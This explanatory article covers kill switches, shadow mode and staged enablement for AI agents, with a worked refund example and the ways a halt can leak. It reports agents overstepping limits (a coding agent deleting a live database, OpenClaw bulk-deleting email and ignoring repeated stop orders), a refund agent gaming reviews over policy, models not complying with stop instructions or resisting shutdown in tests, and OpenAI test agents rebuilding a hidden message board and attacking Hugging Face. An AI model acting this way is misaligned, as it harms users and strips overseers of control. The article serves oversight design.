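# Halt switches, evaluation-only mode and staged enablement for AI systems that act on their own

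## Automated decision systems and the four states they can run in

An automated decision system is software that uses incoming data to choose actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Such systems pay refunds, reroute network traffic, add or remove website servers and drive cars. Some follow fixed rules or a statistical model. A growing number are agents, programs in which a large language model picks the next step and calls other software (its "tools") to perform it.

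Automated decision systems act faster than people can check them, so one fault can produce many bad actions before anyone notices. Operators have three main ways to limit the harm. A halt stops all actions by the whole system or a defined part of it. In evaluation-only mode (also called shadow, silent or dry-run mode), the system receives real inputs and records its decisions, but none takes effect. In staged enablement, operators allow the system's actions step by step as evidence accumulates, usually starting with those that do the least damage when wrong.

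### The decision loop and the execution boundary

An automated decision system repeatedly reads inputs, decides what to do about them, and carries out the decision. A refund system, for example, reads a customer's claim and order history, decides whether the policy allows a refund and, if so, instructs a payment service to send the money. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts the tools of language-model agents similarly. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

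A mistake in reading or deciding does no harm as long as it stays inside the software. The harm starts at the execution boundary, where a decision becomes an effect on the world, such as a payment call or a database write. *Cordon* (2026), a design that applies the logic of database transactions to agents' tool calls, places this boundary at dispatch, when the software sends the effect to a user, a service or an API (an interface through which one program instructs another). Waiting for a bank to confirm a payment would be too late, because by then the software no longer controls the request.

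An automated system finishes deciding on an action shortly before the action takes effect. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a system for governing several agents at once, uses the term "intended action" for an action in this interval, when its target and contents are filled in but it has not been delivered. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out that other software can check, delay or block the action at this point, and all three controls rely on this. A halt blocks every intended action, evaluation-only mode logs each one without delivering it, and staged enablement lets some through and holds back the rest.

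These controls fail if the system can act without going through them. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, proposes an architecture in which every change to the live service passes through a single gate. If a refund system could also issue store credit through a second interface that bypassed the gate, it would continue to issue credit with the gate shut.

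*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) separates proposing an action from having the authority to carry it out. It notes that, between the two, evidence can expire, a new policy can replace the old one, or the action itself can change after someone has approved it. So a refund that the system approved at 2:00 but has not issued by 2:05 has to satisfy the rules in force at 2:05, including a halt ordered at 2:03.

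The controls act at the boundary, so an operator can apply them without changing the model that makes the decisions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of one model with read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another. The harm it can do is very different in the two deployments. Likewise, installing a more capable model is not by itself a reason to allow more actions.

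### The refund example

Suppose a retailer's refund system makes 1,200 decisions an hour. Normally, it wrongly pays a refund in 1% of them, which costs the retailer $50 each time. Then a fault, perhaps a bad update to the refund policy file, raises the error rate to 10%.

- Normal running: 1,200 × 0.01 × $50 = $600 an hour
- With the fault: 1,200 × 0.10 × $50 = $6,000 an hour

The retailer was already losing $600 of that $6,000 and had presumably accepted it as a price of automation, so the increase is $5,400. For judging a halt the full $6,000 is the better figure, because a halt stops the ordinary errors along with the new ones. It works out at $100 a minute. If the fault begins at eight in the evening and nobody looks until eight the next morning, the retailer has lost $72,000. (Real systems also refuse valid claims, and real refunds vary in size. The example ignores both to keep the sums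 short.)

The fault is easy to miss because nine decisions in ten are still correct while it lasts. A supervisor who checks five decisions at random will find all five correct about 59% of the time.

Digital Today relays a similar real case, described by Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, in which a customer service agent began approving refunds against company policy. Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, drawing on the American broadcaster CNBC, explains that the improper refunds brought in good reviews, and the agent came to optimise for reviews over policy. Viswesan did not attribute this to a technical defect. A "fault" in the sense of the example can therefore occur without a crash or an error message, even if every payment goes through as the payment service expects.

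### The four states

At any moment the refund system, or any system like it, is in one of four states.

| State | Does the system make decisions? | What passes the execution boundary? | Normal next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully enabled | Yes | Every action in the system's remit | Partly enabled, evaluation-only, halted |
| Partly enabled | Yes | Only actions within limits the operator has set | Fully enabled, evaluation-only, halted |
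| Evaluation-only | Yes, and it records them | Nothing | Partly enabled, halted |
| Halted | Usually not | Nothing | Evaluation-only, sometimes partly enabled |

Partly enabled is the broadest of the four states. The operator may limit the type, size or rate of the system's actions, or the share of live cases on which it may act, which engineers call its exposure. At an exposure of 10%, the refund system would act on 120 of the 1,200 claims that arrive each hour, and staff would handle the other 1,080. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and each tool. One system can therefore be in several states at once. For example, an operator could halt refunds but still let the system change delivery addresses.

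An action outside the limits can be replaced with a safer one instead of being dropped. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes fixing a "safe default" for each action in advance, a version that serves the same purpose and commits the operator to as little as possible. For example, the agent drafts a payment for someone to approve instead of paying the invoice, and saves an email as a draft instead of sending it.

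A customer waiting for a refund cannot tell evaluation-only mode from the halted state, because neither pays refunds, but only evaluation-only mode gives the operator a log of the system's decisions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines shadow mode as running the agent on real inputs while blocking its side effects, and recommends using the resulting records in later tests. If the faulty refund system spends an hour in evaluation-only mode, the retailer pays out nothing and gets a log of 1,200 decisions, about 120 of them wrong. Staff can identify the errors, look for what they have in common, repair the system and check whether the error rate falls back to 1%.

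Evaluation-only mode requires more trust than a halt because the software keeps running and reading customers' data, and the retailer depends on the block at the boundary to hold. An operator who doubts the block, or who suspects that an intruder has taken control of the system, has good reason to prefer a halt.

In the meantime, the retailer also needs another way to process the 1,200 claims that still arrive every hour, such as an older program or a team of staff. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the new system logs what it would have done while the existing controller keeps acting.

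A system normally gains freedom one state at a time, from evaluation-only to partly enabled and then to fully enabled. It can skip states when its freedom is being reduced, and in an emergency it should. After a halt, it is cautious to restart in evaluation-only mode, though an operator who has found and fixed a small fault may go directly to partly enabled. Operators should avoid going straight back to fully enabled, because if the repair has failed, the retailer will again be losing $6,000 an hour.

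Zhao and colleagues treat promotion as reversible and would return an enabled system to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increased or the measurements it depends on changed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar scheme for agents that modify themselves. A proposed change starts as a candidate, passes an audit, runs live within tight limits (a "canary") and only then becomes permanent. If the canary fails, the agent returns to its previous configuration. The paper also warns that restoring the old configuration does not reverse actions the agent has already taken in the outside world, which is true of any change of state. Halting the refund system an hour into the fault prevents the next hour's $6,000 loss but does not recover the money lost in the first hour.

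### Where the three controls come from

The halt is older than computers. TechTarget's guide to AI kill switches compares them to the red emergency-stop button beside factory machines, and Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds a legal ancestor in the continuous brakes that Congress required on interstate trains in 1893. Electronic trading extended the idea to software that acts on its own, with kill switches that cancel a firm's open orders and block new ones. The other two controls come more from ordinary software engineering. A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a running program on or off without installing a new version, and in a gradual release a company gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. Engineers also run new versions on copies of live traffic and discard the results, which is effectively evaluation-only mode. Perez warns against thinking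 of any stop as merely a device. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and died ten days later. Riders had passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button.

### Why write access raises the stakes

Until recently, most language models produced text, and a person decided what to do with it. An agent with write access, meaning permission to change data or set off transactions in a live system, acts on its output itself. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network and IT operations, mistakes by an advisory system mainly waste time and mislead people, whereas an agent that can execute may make unsafe changes that are slow to reverse.

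Write access is spreading quickly. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and found that action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65%. Stein measured use by downloads, which show what developers installed but only suggest what their agents did. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, although tools for financial transactions are growing fast.

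Published evidence on how such agents perform has not kept up. Of the 22 language-model systems for service operations that Zhao and colleagues audited, fourteen only give advice, six investigate with read-only access and two can make changes. Neither of those two has been tested in a controlled comparison of outcomes in a live service. The audit covers one field and counts only the authority each system used when its developers evaluated it, so it does not contradict Stein's figures. But it does suggest that companies are granting write access well ahead of research on its effects.

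Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions with the company's models, offers some reassurance. According to the summary in Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, 80% of actions came from agents with some safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% were irreversible. But such averages are little guide to the worst single action, which can be enough to cause serious harm.

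In 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that the agent was supposed to be doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem and deleted the data with one call to the hosting provider, Railway. This all took nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data. Its website had allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used carried out deletions immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there.

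No operator could have ordered a halt in time to prevent that deletion. A limit already in place at the boundary could have prevented it, either evaluation-only mode or a partly enabled state that excluded deletions. A halt is more useful for the refund fault, because no single wrong payment matters much and the losses build up at $100 a minute. A halt that takes effect within five minutes of the fault's onset limits them to about $500.

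## Engaging a halt: where the switch acts and how the stop takes effect

Some actions still get through after someone orders a halt. How many depends on how fast the order spreads and how much work the system has already passed on to others.

### The path of a stop order

Large automated systems usually run many copies of one program, called workers, which share the load. To start a halt, a person or a monitoring program centrally sets a flag, which is a stored value such as "refunds: halted". Once a worker reads the flag, it holds the actions still waiting in its queue. In-flight actions, which the worker has already begun or handed to another system, either run to the end or respond to a request to cancel.

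T-Systems' *Execution Management*, the documentation for a platform that runs language-model agents, describes what happens when a user presses the stop button. The platform first closes the connection that carries the agent's text to the screen, then sends a cancel request to the server. The server signals the program that runs the agent's steps in sequence. That program checks for the signal when the current round of work ends, and stops there. The text therefore stops before the agent does, and a payment or deletion in the current round may still go through.

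The refund system handles 20 claims a minute. Suppose for simplicity that it pays all of them, and that each worker keeps its own copy of the flag, refreshed every 30 seconds, to avoid checking the central store each time. A worker that refreshed its copy just before the halt will keep using the old one for almost 30 seconds.

- Refunds that old copies let through: 20 × 0.5 = up to 10
- Refunds already with the payment provider: 40
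- Refunds paid after the stop order: up to 50

At the 10% error rate during the fault, about five of the 50 payments are wrong, which costs the retailer $250. Refreshing the flag every five seconds would cut the 10 to two at most, but it wouldn't affect the 40 already queued with the provider. The retailer can ask the provider to cancel those, but the provider may be unable to. A better precaution is to hand payments over only as fast as the provider processes them. The queue then builds up on the retailer's side of the execution boundary, where a halt can hold it.

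An order can take anywhere from seconds to tens of minutes to spread. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for containing faults among cooperating agents and reports tests at three sites. In the main tests, 99% of control commands to the busiest site took effect within about 2.3 seconds, whereas Google's "red button" took 40 minutes during a 2025 outage.

### Checking before every action

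A worker that checks the flag at the start of a job learns only that no halt was in force at that moment. Suppose a refund worker checks once and then pays a batch of 100 claims at 20 a minute. If the operator orders a halt after one minute, the worker pays the other 80 anyway. If it checks before each payment, it pays at most the one it is already sending. (A check that had gone stale during a delay helped cause a large AWS outage in 2025.)

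*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools, compares the same two choices for agents. Checking once per step adds little overhead, but a tool can start after the stop. Checking before every tool call and every new request to the model prevents this. The guide also recommends that a stop withdraw any open requests for human approval, since someone might otherwise approve an action from a run that has ended. If a stop arrives while the agent is waiting to repeat a failed call, the software can mistake the stop for another failure and retry.

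Even a check made immediately before an action leaves a short gap in which a halt can arrive. Zhan and colleagues close it with a lock, a device that lets only one piece of code proceed at a time. Their gateway takes the lock, checks the action again and records it as committed before passing it on. A stop order has to take the same lock, so every action either comes before the stop or meets it. In simplified form:

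```
to carry out an action:
    take the lock                     # a stop order needs the same lock
    read the halt flag                # a fresh read, no stored copy
    if the flag says "halted" or cannot be read:
        put the action in the held queue
    else:
        record the action as sent
        send the action
    release the lock
```

The extra check adds little delay. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) measured about one millisecond per change for a gate that checks every action. That is negligible for a system making 20 payments a minute, so the 30-second copy in the refund example saves too little time to be worthwhile.

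### Four places to act

An operator can apply a halt at four points, and each leaves something running.

| Where the halt acts | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | Whatever the model stops in response | Everything, if the model carries on |
| Check at the execution boundary | Every action that goes through the check | The model's reasoning and its running costs, actions that bypass the check, work already handed over |
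| Withdrawal of credentials | Calls that need those credentials, by any route | Access under other credentials, jobs that other systems have already accepted |
| Termination of the process | The program, and any programs killed along with it | Sub-agents on other machines, scheduled jobs, automatic restarts, other systems' queues |

A message is the easiest of the four to send and the least reliable. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a routine server check and ordered them to stop partway through. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop once in 40 attempts. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in the output of a command, and they always acknowledged it when it came as a message in the conversation, but only after finishing the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 attempts at the same task.

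In a further test with six models, the agents obeyed 28 of 120 stop orders, or 23%. Munirathinam then added a program around the model that ended the run as soon as the order appeared, and it stopped all 120. The model had no part in that decision, so the second result mainly confirms that the program worked. These models are old, and newer ones may comply more often. But one of the six obeyed every order while each of the other five obeyed at most a quarter, so an operator who relies on messages to stop an agent would have to test each model, and test again after every update.

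### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. The agent, OpenClaw, is an open-source program that takes instructions by chat and runs on the user's own computer, in her case a Mac mini. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue had used it on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then pointed it at her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

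The real inbox was much larger, and it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit within the amount of text the model can take in. Compaction removed Yue's instruction, and the agent began to trash and archive emails in bulk.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her as saying that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". By then it had removed hundreds of emails.

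OpenClaw had a stop command that worked outside the model. The software compared each incoming message with a short list of words and ended the run if the whole message matched one. The older tests in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change that followed the incident, list "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". None of Yue's messages matched, so the software presumably passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. A message saying only "stop" might have worked. OpenClaw's release notes show that the developers soon added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list. They kept the rule that the phrase must be the whole message, so a panicking user who words the order some other way can still fail to stop the run.

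Afterwards the agent told Yue that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. That is weak evidence about the cause, because she had just repeated the instruction in her question. Her explanation, that compaction removed the instruction, is more convincing.

The larger fault was in the set-up, not in what Yue called her "rookie mistake". Both her original instruction and her orders to stop were only text for the model to interpret. The task required only permission to read email. A read-only credential, or a check that blocked deletions until she allowed them, would have prevented the harm even when the instruction was lost.

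### Putting the switch outside the model

Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, which is another reason to put the switch where the model cannot access it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents lists interruptibility as one of ten principles: people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The report recommends that developers build these controls outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. It also recommends graded responses, from slowing an agent down, through pausing and isolating it, to shutting it down completely. The organisation that deploys the agent decides how serious a problem must be to justify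 each response.

Under the guidance, whoever controls the environment an agent acts in is responsible for reversing its effects. That may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. This is the hardest part to satisfy, because a mail provider can restore a deleted message from the trash, but nobody can undo a recipient's having read one. The principle is also voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives similar advice in a case study of OpenClaw, recommending that kill switches run on a separate control system that the agent cannot alter.

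### Blocking actions at the boundary

A check at the execution boundary meets these requirements if it covers every action. The stop controls in agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, often fail to do so. Khan tested six of them with small programs that contained no model and recorded exactly when each action took effect. None of the six reliably held back every action during a pause or after a cancellation or timeout.

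The most common failure involved actions running in parallel. In five frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, a request for human approval paused one branch while another branch carried out its action. An email could go out while a person was still deciding whether to allow it. Some tools also finished running after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. When Khan ran the unmodified software with real models, an action went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear. An operator could therefore use such a framework for months before discovering that a pause stops only part of the system.

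Zhan and colleagues reviewed the official documentation of seven frameworks and protocols and found that most treat cancellation as a request. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, the program that receives a cancellation may ignore it. Under A2A, a standard for passing tasks between agents, the operator has to cancel tasks one by one, with no guarantee that any will stop. CrewAI has no stop command at all, only limits on time and number of steps.

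Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass before it takes effect. In tests, it blocked all the failures Khan had found and still let approved actions through. Like any boundary control, it works only if no action can bypass it.

### Withdrawing credentials

If an operator doubts that the gate will stop every call, they can withdraw the agent's credentials so that the halt takes effect at the service receiving the call. The payment service then rejects the call because the agent's key no longer works, whichever route the call took.

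Okta, a company that manages digital identities, tells administrators to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. After that, the agent cannot obtain new tokens, the temporary passes that a program presents with each request. Tokens it already holds stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them as well. If the faulty refund system held a token with an hour left and the administrator forgot to revoke it, the retailer could lose another $6,000.

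Revoking an agent's access can also cut off healthy programs that share its permissions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains how to block everyone who is using a role, which is a shared set of permissions. Giving each agent its own role keeps the block from affecting other programs. The block does not apply to anyone who takes up the role afterwards, so an agent could regain access unless the administrator also removes its entitlement to the role.

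### Killing the process and finding what is left

Killing the process is the software equivalent of cutting the power, as opposed to a controlled stop. It works even if the agent ignores every message, as Yue found, but it loses any half-finished work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends killing the whole process group, meaning the program and any programs it has started on that machine. Even then, a kill that lands in the first moments of a run, before the software is ready to handle a stop signal, can leave the agent's command running on its own.

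Halting an agent on one machine does not stop work it has started elsewhere. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the agent may have delegated tasks to other agents, scheduled actions for later, changed shared settings, or saved instructions that other programs will read. Many servers also restart crashed programs automatically, and they may restart a killed agent because it can look like a crashed one.

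OpenAI met a version of this problem in July 2026, during internal tests of its models' hacking abilities. Zhan and colleagues recount that agents meant to be isolated from one another had turned a shared software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. The halt had stopped the running agents, but new ones started with the same access.

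*Safe AI Evaluation* proposes a shutdown controller that records everything agents start and stores the record where they cannot modify it. On a stop order, the controller uses the record to find related work, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. It then checks for anything that could continue or restart. For the refund system, this would include the 40 payments at the provider and any job set to retry failed payments overnight. The controller can stop only what the operator still controls, so for the 40 payments it can at best ask the provider to cancel them and report the response.

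### The scope of a halt

A halt can cover one request, one session, one type of action, one agent or the whole fleet. The retailer could block a single suspicious claim, everything in one customer's conversation, all store credit, one refund agent, or every agent it runs.

MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which offers a similar range. MuleSoft says an operator can stop a single request, a session, one agent instance or an entire tenant, meaning everything under one customer's account. Although the company is promoting its own product, it makes a sound argument that people are readier to act on a suspicion when stops are narrow and easy to undo, because a false alarm causes only seconds of downtime.

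The company also told Axios that the kill order holds even if the agent tries to evade it (*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*), but that depends on the installation. According to the product's documentation, MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the switch refuses a particular agent's identity at the model proxy, a gateway between agents and the models they use. Administrators have to register each agent under its own identity and install the switch on every proxy, and the feature works only on gateways that customers run themselves. The switch cuts the agent off from its model but not from the payment service. The agent then cannot make new decisions, but a payment call already under way could still complete. A retailer using the product would want a check in front of the payment service too.

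Choosing the scope of a halt is difficult because a fault may have spread. Zhan and colleagues demonstrated this with a smart-home service in which a planning agent issued a faulty schedule. An assistant that controlled a desk lamp read the schedule, while a separate automation agent ran two other devices without using it. The alert came after the assistant had read the schedule, so blocking the planner still let through 13 faulty lamp commands, as many as with no halt. Blocking every device command protected the lamp but also stopped the automation agent, which had been working correctly.

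Clearing the queue would not have helped much either. In the researchers' other test workflows, 76 harmful actions were still preventable at the time of the alert, but only one of them had been issued. The other 75 were going to come from work that had not yet run.

Airlock, the researchers' own system, records which agents have read what and blocks only actions that depend on the faulty output. In the smart-home test, it stopped every faulty lamp command without interfering with the automation agent. In a stress test with 63 agents, however, its central log fell tens of seconds behind events, and harmful actions got through after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. Until such tracing works at scale, an operator who does not know how far a fault has spread should generally start with a wide halt and narrow it later. If the refund agent's decisions also feed an agent that writes to customers, halting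 refunds alone would leave the second agent promising money that the retailer will not send.

### When the stop order does not arrive

A worker that cannot reach the flag store cannot check whether a halt is in force. It can either fail closed, blocking its actions until it can read the flag again, or fail open and continue to act.

Railways adopted the fail-closed principle long ago. Perez cites an 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, whose crews warned approaching trains with small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Many chemical plants follow the same principle, so a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state.

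Software often fails open, sometimes by choice. Munirathinam built a tool that delivers warnings to agents through Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers, and made it fail open so that a fault in the tool could not block the servers' normal work. That is sensible for an advisory notice but would be a bad choice for a halt on payments.

If the refund system fails closed, 20 claims a minute pile up until the connection returns. If it fails open, the retailer cannot stop it during the outage, which costs $100 a minute if the refund fault is active. Late refunds are easier to fix than wrong ones, so the system should fail closed. The retailer can avoid stopping for every brief network problem by letting workers use the last known value for a few seconds before they block. The choice is harder for systems that are dangerous to stop.

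Permissions that expire make stopping the default. Each worker holds a short-lived permit, often called a lease, and can act only until it expires. A separate control program renews the permits during normal operation. To order a halt, the operator tells this program to stop renewing them. Renewals also stop if the control program crashes or the network fails, so the refund system halts without anyone having to reach it. In the pseudocode, this adds a condition that holds the action if the permit has expired.

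With a 60-second permit, the refund system could make up to 20 more payments after the permit's last renewal, or up to 100 with a five-minute permit. Shorter permits stop the system sooner but also make it more likely to halt over a brief network fault. Many operators will therefore want a flag for speed and a permit as a backstop. A permit can also limit quantity, for example to 20 refunds or 60 seconds, whichever comes first, which helps if a fault makes the system pay much faster. In Zhan and colleagues' design, software on each host, outside the agents, ends any task that exceeds its time limit or quota.

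Cloud companies already offer people and outside firms access that expires. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* describes sessions for outside suppliers that end automatically after an approved period and can be revoked earlier in an emergency. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed applying the idea to hardware, with AI chips that would run only under a valid licence.

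The agent must not be able to renew its own permit, and renewal should depend on some evidence that the system is working properly. A timer that renewed every permit without checking for this evidence would have let the faulty refund system keep paying all night.

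## What triggers a halt and who may order it

A monitoring program or a person starts a halt when the evidence of a fault is strong enough. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays halts for real faults. In the refund example, each minute of waiting costs $100.

### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger is a measurement with a limit. When the measurement passes the limit, the monitoring program sets the halt flag without human approval. The table lists five common measurements and how each could miss the refund fault.

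| What the program measures | Faults it catches well | Why it could miss the refund fault |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a set number of decisions | A rise in wrong decisions | Nobody knows yet that the refunds are wrong |
| Money spent in a period | Very large or very numerous payments | Total spending rises by only about 13% |
| Actions per minute | A program that suddenly speeds up | The system still makes 20 decisions a minute |
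| Repeated calls | An agent stuck in a loop | Each wrong refund goes to a different customer |
| Arrival of monitoring data | A crashed or disconnected checker | The checker is still running |

The 13% increase assumes that 800 of the 1,200 hourly claims deserve a refund and that every refund is $50. The system then pays out $40,600 an hour normally and $46,000 during the fault. A busy evening could produce the same increase, so a spending limit tight enough to catch this fault would also halt the system during busy periods. The retailer should still set a looser limit to cap the loss from unforeseen faults, such as a bug that adds two zeros to every payment.

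RTS 6, the EU's technical rules for firms that trade by algorithm, already requires them to limit how many times a trading strategy can execute repeatedly. When a strategy reaches the limit, the trading system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

The checker should report how many decisions it has examined as well as how many were wrong, because a count of zero errors could mean either that the system is doing well or that the checker has crashed. Even at a 1% error rate, about one in seven batches of 200 decisions contains no errors. If the number examined stops rising for a few minutes, the monitoring program can halt refunds.

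### Choosing the error threshold

Suppose the monitoring program counts errors in consecutive windows of 200 decisions. The refund system fills a window every ten minutes, which makes 144 a day. At the normal 1% error rate a window contains two errors on average, but chance sometimes produces more. The Poisson formula, a standard approximation for counts of rare events, gives the probability of eight or more:

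1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + … + 2⁷/7!) ≈ 0.0011

A program that trips at eight errors will therefore halt a healthy system in about 0.11% of windows, or once every six days or so. (The exact binomial calculation gives 0.10%, or about once a week.)

During the fault, errors arrive at two a minute. A window contains 20 on average, and more than 99.9% of windows contain at least eight. If the fault begins with a new window and the program halts the system at the eighth error instead of waiting for the window to end, the halt comes about four minutes into the fault. By then the retailer has lost about $400.

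A higher threshold causes fewer false halts but misses more small faults, such as a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%.

| Errors needed to trip | False halts in normal running | Chance of tripping in one window at a 3% error rate | Chance at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About eight a day | 7 in 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | One every six days | 1 in 4 | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | One every five months | 1 in 12 | Over 99% |

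For the 10% fault, raising the threshold from eight to ten delays the halt by about a minute and costs $100, which is worth it to avoid more than 50 false halts a year. The 3% fault costs only $30 a minute but takes longer to catch. With a threshold of eight, the program takes about 40 minutes on average to catch it, and the retailer loses $1,200. With a threshold of ten, it takes about two hours, and the loss is $3,600.

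The retailer can avoid this problem by keeping two counts. It could halt the system at ten errors in 200 decisions, or at 25 errors in an hour, when 12 are normal. The hourly count would add a false halt about every two months. It would catch a 3% error rate about 98% of the time once the fault had lasted for a full counting hour.

These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. One confusingly worded promotion might produce a dozen wrong refunds in ten minutes without any fault in the system. Clustering will make false halts more frequent than the formula predicts, so before enabling a new trigger, an operator should run it on past records and count how often it would have fired.

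### Errors that become visible late

An error count works only if the checker can recognise a wrong refund within minutes. Many wrong refunds are discovered later, when an accountant reconciles the books or a returned parcel turns out to be empty. If that takes three days, the retailer loses $432,000 before the first error from the fault is counted, whatever the threshold. Customers are unlikely to report the errors, because few people complain about money they should not have received.

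One remedy is to have staff immediately recheck a random sample. If they recheck 60 decisions an hour, they will find at least one error in about half of all hours when the system is working normally, and about six errors an hour during the fault. If four errors in an hour trigger a halt, it would come about 40 minutes into the fault, after a loss of $4,000, and there would be a false halt about every 12 days. The loss is ten times what it would be with immediate error counts, but this is far better than waiting three days.

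The retailer can also watch the share of claims approved, which is available at once and tends to move with the errors. If 800 claims an hour deserve a refund, the system normally approves about 812, and chance typically moves that by about 16 either way. During the fault it approves 920. A product recall could also push approvals up, so this measurement may be better for alerting a person than for halting the system automatically.

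### Who may order a halt

People can notice problems that no measurement covers. For example, a call-centre worker might hear from several customers that the refund agent asked them for a good review. The worker's suspicion helps only if the company lets them act on it or quickly pass it to someone who can.

Perez compares who may order a stop in other industries. Anyone may stop an escalator, because the danger is obvious and stopping is usually safe. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was supposed to prevent, so trained operators shut the process down in a set order. More people can safely have the power to order a stop when it can do less harm.

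A halt on refunds mostly makes customers wait, so it is more like stopping an escalator. The retailer could let anyone in customer service, finance or security halt refunds without approval, and reserve the power to halt every agent in the company for a smaller on-call group. Wide authority invites misuse, which is why railways fine passengers who use emergency controls without reasonable cause. For staff, it is probably enough to record who ordered each halt and why, since punishing honest false alarms would soon lead to fewer warnings.

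The retailer, the payment provider and the company that supplies the model can each stop part of the system, but they have different information. The model company may see an agent behaving strangely without knowing that it pays refunds, while the retailer knows what the agent does but may not see the same behaviour in agents run by the model company's other customers. They need to agree in advance who will call whom and what each will do when called.

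### OpenAI's alert of 27 June

On 27 June 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the company's research environment. OpenAI was running the internal hacking tests described earlier and had deliberately switched off some of its production safeguards. Responders traced the activity to one of the tests, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

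The attack on Hugging Face followed about two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that another team at OpenAI had seen related behaviour a month before the June alert. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The decision on 27 June was harder to get right at the time than it looks now. Suspicious activity probably seemed normal in a test of hacking, and tracing it to that test would have seemed to explain the alert. But knowing which test had caused the activity did not show that the activity was safe. It is also uncertain whether a halt that day would have prevented the attack, since the halt in early July, after a second alert, did not prevent it.

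In August, OpenAI announced a stricter rule in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it now pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The monitoring is compulsory for tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools. OpenAI extended it to all tool use by Astra, a newer model with possibly critical hacking abilities. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent.

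### What changes when stopping is the default

On 27 June, the staff needed a reason to stop the system, whereas the August rule would have required a reason to keep it running. The two approaches give the same result when the evidence is clear. If it is still unclear after half an hour, staff would leave the system running under the June approach and pause it under the August rule.

The refund example shows why stopping can be right even when a fault is unlikely. Suppose an hour's halt costs the retailer $1,200 in extra staff work. An hour of running costs $6,000 if the fault is real and $600 if it is not. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, halting is cheaper when

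6,000*p* + 600(1 − *p*) > 1,200

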